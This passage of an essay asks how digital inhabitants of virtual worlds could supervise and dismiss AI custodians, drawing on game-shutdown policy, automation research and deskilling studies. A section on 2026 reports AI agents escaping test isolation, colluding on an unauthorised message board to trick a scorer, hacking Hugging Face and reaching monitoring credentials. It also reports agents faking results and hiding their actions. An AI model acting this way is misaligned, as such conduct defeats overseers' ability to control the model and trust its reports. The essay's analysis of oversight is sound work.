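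The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative* (2026), its formal reply of 16 June, reports that publishers' representatives said they might have to redesign games extensively to remove their dependence on company servers. They added that some games contain music, brands or software licensed only for a limited time, and that private servers might have weak security and moderation, which could expose players to harm. Consumer groups answered that some single-player games contact a server only to check who is playing, so publishers could easily keep those working. They also said that players mostly wanted to keep their games rather than get refunds.

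The Commission declined to propose the law and said that such an obligation "would not be proportionate". It gave weight to publishers' intellectual property, compliance costs and freedom to end a service. It intends instead to explore a voluntary code of conduct with the industry. The code might include clearer labels and help for museums and archives that preserve games.

Existing European law gives users some protection. Companies must tell customers how long a contract lasts and how it can end, and a term that lets a company close a service without clear reasons or reasonable notice may be unfair and so not binding. Users can also get some of their money back. If somebody pays €50 for five years of a game and the publisher closes it after four, the publisher owes them €10. They should also get a refund for any unspent game currency. When a contract has no fixed length, the refund depends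 on how long a customer could reasonably have expected the game to last, and the EU's highest court has not yet ruled on what that means.

A refund of this kind would be little use to an inhabitant, because it would compensate them for the missing year of service but not for losing their home and perhaps everyone they knew. The campaign's demand would help more, because a community with working server software could move to another host. However, publishers' worries about security would be more serious if a badly run server could kill somebody.

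Scott expects to get a law by another route. Bailey (2026), in *EU rules against Stop Killing Games*, quotes him as saying that the Commission "is no longer the deciding factor". The campaign now wants members of the European Parliament to put its demands into the planned Digital Fairness Act, according to Root.cz's *Iniciativa Stop Killing Games neuspěla s návrhem zákona u Evropské komise*. PocketGamer.biz's *The European Commission responds to Stop Destroying Videogames campaign* reports that the Commission plans to start talks with publishers and consumers by the end of 2026.

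Others are trying the courts and American legislatures. A French consumer group sued Ubisoft over The Crew in March, according to HWSW's *Egyelőre nem segít az EU a játszhatatlanná vált játékok ügyében*. Representative Ritchie Torres has announced a bill that would require publishers to provide an offline mode before closing a game's servers, but he has not yet formally introduced it or published the text, according to Digital Trends' *A new US bill could finally stop publishers from taking away games*. Tom's Hardware's *New York rep announces game ownership bill* describes a Pennsylvania bill that would let publishers choose between an offline mode, community servers and a refund of at least 25 per cent.

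### How far competition and reputation protect users

Operators have often treated users better than the law required, probably in part because of the competition that Chalmers hoped for. *Phantoms Crashers and Harassers* (2020), a study of how people govern social spaces in virtual reality, cites the legal scholar David Post, who predicted that competition between platforms would create a market in rules, where people's choices would largely determine the law of cyberspace. LambdaMOO's many offshoots and CCP's retreat in 2011 fit this prediction.

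How well competition restrains an operator depends on how many users would leave. Suppose an operator has a million users who each pay $10 a month, and an unpopular change would bring in another $500,000 a month. The change loses money if it drives away more than 5 per cent of users. If leaving means losing their friends and homes, perhaps only 1 per cent go, and the operator gains $400,000 a month. If the users are in tanks and cannot leave, the operator no longer risks losing them.

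An operator's concern for its reputation can help people even when few of them can leave. Horizon Worlds had a small audience, but its fans won a concession from Meta, one of the world's largest companies, in a day. In *Meta Backtracks on Horizon Worlds VR Shutdown as Strategy Shifts to Mobile*, Carey (2026) takes this as a sign that a small, vocal group can still influence an operator. AltspaceVR's users had a similar success in 2017, when the company ran out of money and gave about a week's notice that it would close. Their protests attracted attention, the company kept the servers running, and Microsoft bought it that October.

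Some operators seem to act partly out of goodwill. Ramen VR, a small studio, stopped developing its virtual reality game Zenith in the summer of 2024, after losing players and struggling with server costs. It promised to keep the servers online as long as it could, and they stayed up for more than two years. Johnson (2026), in *VR MMORPG Zenith*, reported in October that the servers would close on 18 December.

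These cases deserve as much weight as the closures, but competition and reputation restrain a company most when it wants to stay in the business. Once it has decided to shut a world, the threat of losing customers no longer deters it. Microsoft and Meta had each listened to users or rescued a world, but both later moved on when their plans changed.

An operator's concern for its reputation might still protect full-time inhabitants for as long as it hoped to recruit more of them. Few people would move in if they heard that the company had starved earlier customers. This protection would weaken once most of the people willing to move in had done so, or if the operator controlled the news that reached outsiders.

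Courts and states might do more for inhabitants than they do for players today. The Commission weighed publishers' property against the loss of a game, and it might well decide differently if a shutdown would kill people. Ending life support for someone in a tank could be homicide under existing law. That law would protect digital people only where it recognised them as persons, and it would protect neither group if the operator were stronger than the state.

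British energy regulation offers one model for such a law. When an electricity supplier goes bankrupt, the regulator can appoint another to take over its customers, and the power stays on. The regulator did this for more than 2 million households after a wave of failures that began in 2021. A virtual world would be harder to transfer because it depends on particular software and data, whereas electricity is the same whoever sells it. A regulator could transfer its inhabitants safely only if it already had a current copy of both and another operator ready to run them.

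## Whether inhabitants could supervise AI custodians and take control back

A regulator could move inhabitants to a new operator only after somebody found out that the old one was failing. Similarly, to dismiss an AI custodian, inhabitants would have to notice a failure, understand it, have the skill and means to act, and act in time.

Inhabitants would have to complete all four of these steps to remove the custodian. Suppose they are equally likely to succeed at each step once they have completed the earlier ones. They would then need an 84 per cent chance at each step to reverse half of all failures, and a 97 per cent chance to reverse nine in ten.

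### Noticing and understanding a failure

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examined this problem in factories and aircraft whose controls had become largely automatic. Designers who think people are unreliable automate what they can and leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. They also ask people to monitor the machine, but even a highly motivated person can watch a display attentively for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm helps, but someone still has to notice if it stops working.

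Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks slowly, the system pumps harder and the readings stay normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI custodian would probably compensate far better than the systems Bainbridge wrote about in 1983, so inhabitants might not learn of a problem until it was beyond repair, even if the custodian meant no harm.

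People can notice a fault without understanding it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators knew within seconds that something was wrong. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on their panel showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. They assumed the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. Nobody shut a backup valve for more than two hours, and by then part of the core was melting. Inhabitants who relied on a custodian's reports would have the same difficulty interpreting every reading.

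Supervision is also harder when a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. Bainbridge points out that nobody can check such a computer's decisions in real time, so the supervisor can only judge whether they look acceptable. But the factory bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, so she calls the supervisor's job "an impossible task". She proposes making the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Inhabitants could ask the same of a custodian and accept a more expensive power supply.

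### Whether unused skills fade

An operator who has only watched a process for years may no longer be able to run it. Bainbridge adds that operators take over when conditions are abnormal, which demands more skill than routine work. She feared that the automated plants of her time were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience.

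In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. A co-pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never worked out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the automation or recognising instrument failures. Inhabitants would need such mental skills more than manual ones, because they could send robots to do the physical work.

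The best-known recent evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist looks for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen, and whether it was on depended on the date of the examination. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

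Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) when working without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, still lower than before its introduction, although that difference could be due to chance.

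The study did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so other changes may have affected the results. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the centres' workload in the study rose from 795 examinations to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

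A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which needs no laboratory confirmation. The experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The less experienced doctors found them in 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent afterwards, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the final rate was no better than the first. These doctors seem neither to have lost skill nor to have learned much from the AI.

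Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may be temporary, since they were still using AI on other days. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a hospital for three years. Only half of its examination rooms had AI, and the study found no decline in the rooms without it, though general improvement over that time could have hidden a small loss. Overall, the evidence that AI erodes experienced doctors' skill is weak.

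These results should be less reassuring to inhabitants than to doctors, because every doctor in the three studies kept steering the instrument and looking at the screen. Inhabitants would give up the whole job, perhaps for decades, and their children would never have done it.

### How much time they would have

The faster digital people run, the more time they have to respond. At one tenth of normal speed, they experience one day while ten pass outside. They might accept this to save electricity or to use encryption, which Christiano thought could plausibly slow them by a factor of ten.

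If a cooling system will fail in 30 days and the repair takes 5, inhabitants must decide within 25 outside days. In general, if the deadline is *D* days away, the physical work takes *W* days and the inhabitants run at *k* times normal speed, they have *k*(*D* − *W*) days of their own time to decide.

| Inhabitants' speed | Time they would have to decide | How long the repair would feel |
|---|---|---|
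| One tenth | 2.5 days | 12 hours |
| Normal | 25 days | 5 days |
| Ten times | 250 days | 50 days |
| A thousand times | 68 years | 14 years |

If the simulation ran at one tenth of normal speed, a parliament that needed a week to debate the repair would miss the deadline, because its week would last 70 days outside. At a thousand times normal speed, the parliament could hold several elections before the deadline, but the inhabitants would have to wait 14 years of their own time for the pump.

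Faster minds would also have a better chance of following what a custodian did, which partly answers Bainbridge's objection about checking computers in real time. This advantage would disappear if the custodian ran just as fast. The custodian might also control the inhabitants' speed, and they would not feel a slowdown.

Inhabitants who run slowly could keep a few people on watch at full speed. In a society of a million people running at one tenth of full speed, putting 1,000 of them on watch would increase computing use by only 0.9 per cent. The duty would be unpleasant, because those on watch would live through ten weeks for every week their friends experienced.

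### The work that still needs people

People also need a way to act on a decision to dismiss a custodian. In late 2026 they still have one, because the physical substrate does not run for long without human labour. Bainbridge quotes a remark from 1975 that even highly automated systems, "such as electric power networks", need people to supervise, maintain and expand them. This is still true, though some parts of the substrate need far fewer people than others.

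Even a large data centre typically has only between fifty and a few hundred permanent staff, who replace parts and look after the power and cooling. Some data centres could run without staff for a while. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of 855 servers off Orkney and left it for two years, and only six failed.

Chip making needs many more people. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people, even though machines already carry the wafers around its factories. Installing one of the newest lithography machines, which print the circuits, has taken about 250 engineers six months.

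Grid repair is probably the hardest of these jobs to automate, because every fallen line is in a different place and condition. After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, more than 40,000 workers came to restore power. Humanoid robots have begun to do factory work, but factories are much more predictable than a storm-damaged grid. In 2025 the robotics company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over eleven months, doing the same task at the same station.

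This labour gives the workers leverage, though how quickly a strike would do harm depends on the job. Existing servers would run for years after chip workers stopped, but if power workers stopped and the grid failed, many data centres would have only a day or two of backup fuel. Inhabitants would share this leverage only if they did some of the work themselves, paid the workers, or had their sympathy.

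Human workers would lose the leverage that striking gives them once robots could repair the grid and one another. That leverage would shrink well before the last job disappeared, because a custodian needs only to outlast a strike. Stockpiled parts and private power stations would help it do that even without better robots. Inhabitants could track this by estimating every year how long the substrate would run if all its human workers stopped. If the estimate rose from days to years, a threat to strike would no longer deter the custodian.

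### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

This would matter less if AI systems reliably stayed within their instructions, but in 2026 several did not. In July, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI got around the controls meant to isolate them. Without any person telling them to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data, and compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

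METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated with Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

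People at OpenAI saw warning signs but did not grasp what they meant. One team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff decided that the test need not stop. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board. OpenAI did not begin the investigation that uncovered the attack until 19 July, 11 days after the agents rebuilt the board. Inhabitants of a simulation running at one tenth speed would have experienced those 11 days as just over one day.

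The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 earlier incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents faked results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests.

None of this shows that a future custodian would try to rule anyone. OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks under reduced safeguards, and Greenblatt found that they were trying to pass a test and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But a custodian could do serious damage just by trying to complete a task. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Inhabitants who told a custodian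 to keep every tank running through a severe power shortage might likewise be asking for something it could not do, and would want it to tell them so.

OpenAI did regain control. It stopped the tests, locked away the main model and began repairing its systems, which it could do because it owned the machines and employed people who understood them. Inhabitants who had handed the machines and the expertise to the custodian could not have done the same.

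### Better training and outside auditors

Developers are also getting better at changing how models behave. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported training a model to reason about written rules against covert action. In their tests, the share of cases with covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the fall. Less than a year later, OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded agents for getting answers by forbidden methods. A developer can therefore accidentally undo some of the benefit of good training methods.

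Outside auditing has improved too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and took no payment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models. METR thinks periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than checking each model when it goes on sale. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was never going to be on sale, so European incident-reporting duties did not cover it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

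The auditors still worked on the company's terms. Their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies, the things inhabitants would most want to know about. Inhabitants could do better by writing full access into the custodian's mandate while they could still refuse to move in.

### Practice, inspection and rival custodians

Rotating people through jobs outside the simulation would keep some skills alive. Switzerland does something similar with its army, in which most soldiers are civilians who return for a few weeks of training in several different years. In the earlier example of a society of a million, filling 20,000 outside posts with people who each served three weeks a year would take about 347,000 people, a third of the population. They would learn what a substation looked like, and some would notice if it was falling apart. Three weeks is too short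 to train a grid engineer, so the society would also need long-serving specialists.

Drills have the longest record. Airline pilots return to simulators at least once a year to practise emergencies, and since Three Mile Island, American reactor operators have trained on simulators that copy their own control rooms. Inhabitants could easily train in simulations too, but they should not let the custodian design the exercises. Bainbridge warns that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems. She also suggests a short period of manual control in every shift. A virtual society could go further and run one of its sites without the custodian for a week each year.

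Nuclear power offers a precedent for independent monitoring. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at each operating plant and normally reassigns them within seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. An inspector of an AI custodian would also need instruments that the custodian could not alter. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents reached stored credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. One lesson listed in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that security controls must be independent of one another.

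Several custodians could also check one another. Aircraft makers already use several flight computers, some with different hardware and software written by separate teams. If three custodians each had a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently, the chance that at least two failed together would be about 0.03 per cent. If one failure in ten struck all three at once, that chance would be about four times as high.

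Shared failures are common. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. AI systems can also choose to cooperate. OpenAI's agents did so, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, joined their attack. Custodians from different developers would be safer than copies of one model, but inhabitants would still need to monitor what the custodians sent one another.

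### Mandates that lapse

A mandate that expires unless inhabitants renew it would help a population that had stopped paying attention, because the custodian would lose its authority if they did nothing. Governments have used such time limits for centuries. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. In March 2020, three American surveillance powers adopted in the years after the September 2001 attacks expired because Congress had not renewed them.

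Renewal can also become routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since, at least 46 times. A president can do this by issuing a short notice, whereas Congress must vote to fund the army. Inhabitants would do better to require a vote for each renewal, held only after an independent inspection and a drill.

Letting a mandate lapse is harder when lives depend on the service. When funding for much of the US government ran out in October 2025, air traffic controllers had to work without pay for most of the 43 days before Congress restored it. Nobody wanted to leave aircraft unguided. Inhabitants would be just as unwilling to turn off their life support, so a custodian could count on them to renew its mandate however badly it had behaved.

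After a lapse, somebody else would therefore have to take over the work. People with bodies might be able to leave, as in Rodley's evacuation plan, but digital people would need a second custodian or a human crew ready to step in. The replacement would also need physical control of the pumps and power switches, and the yearly week without the custodian could show whether the custodian gave up that control.
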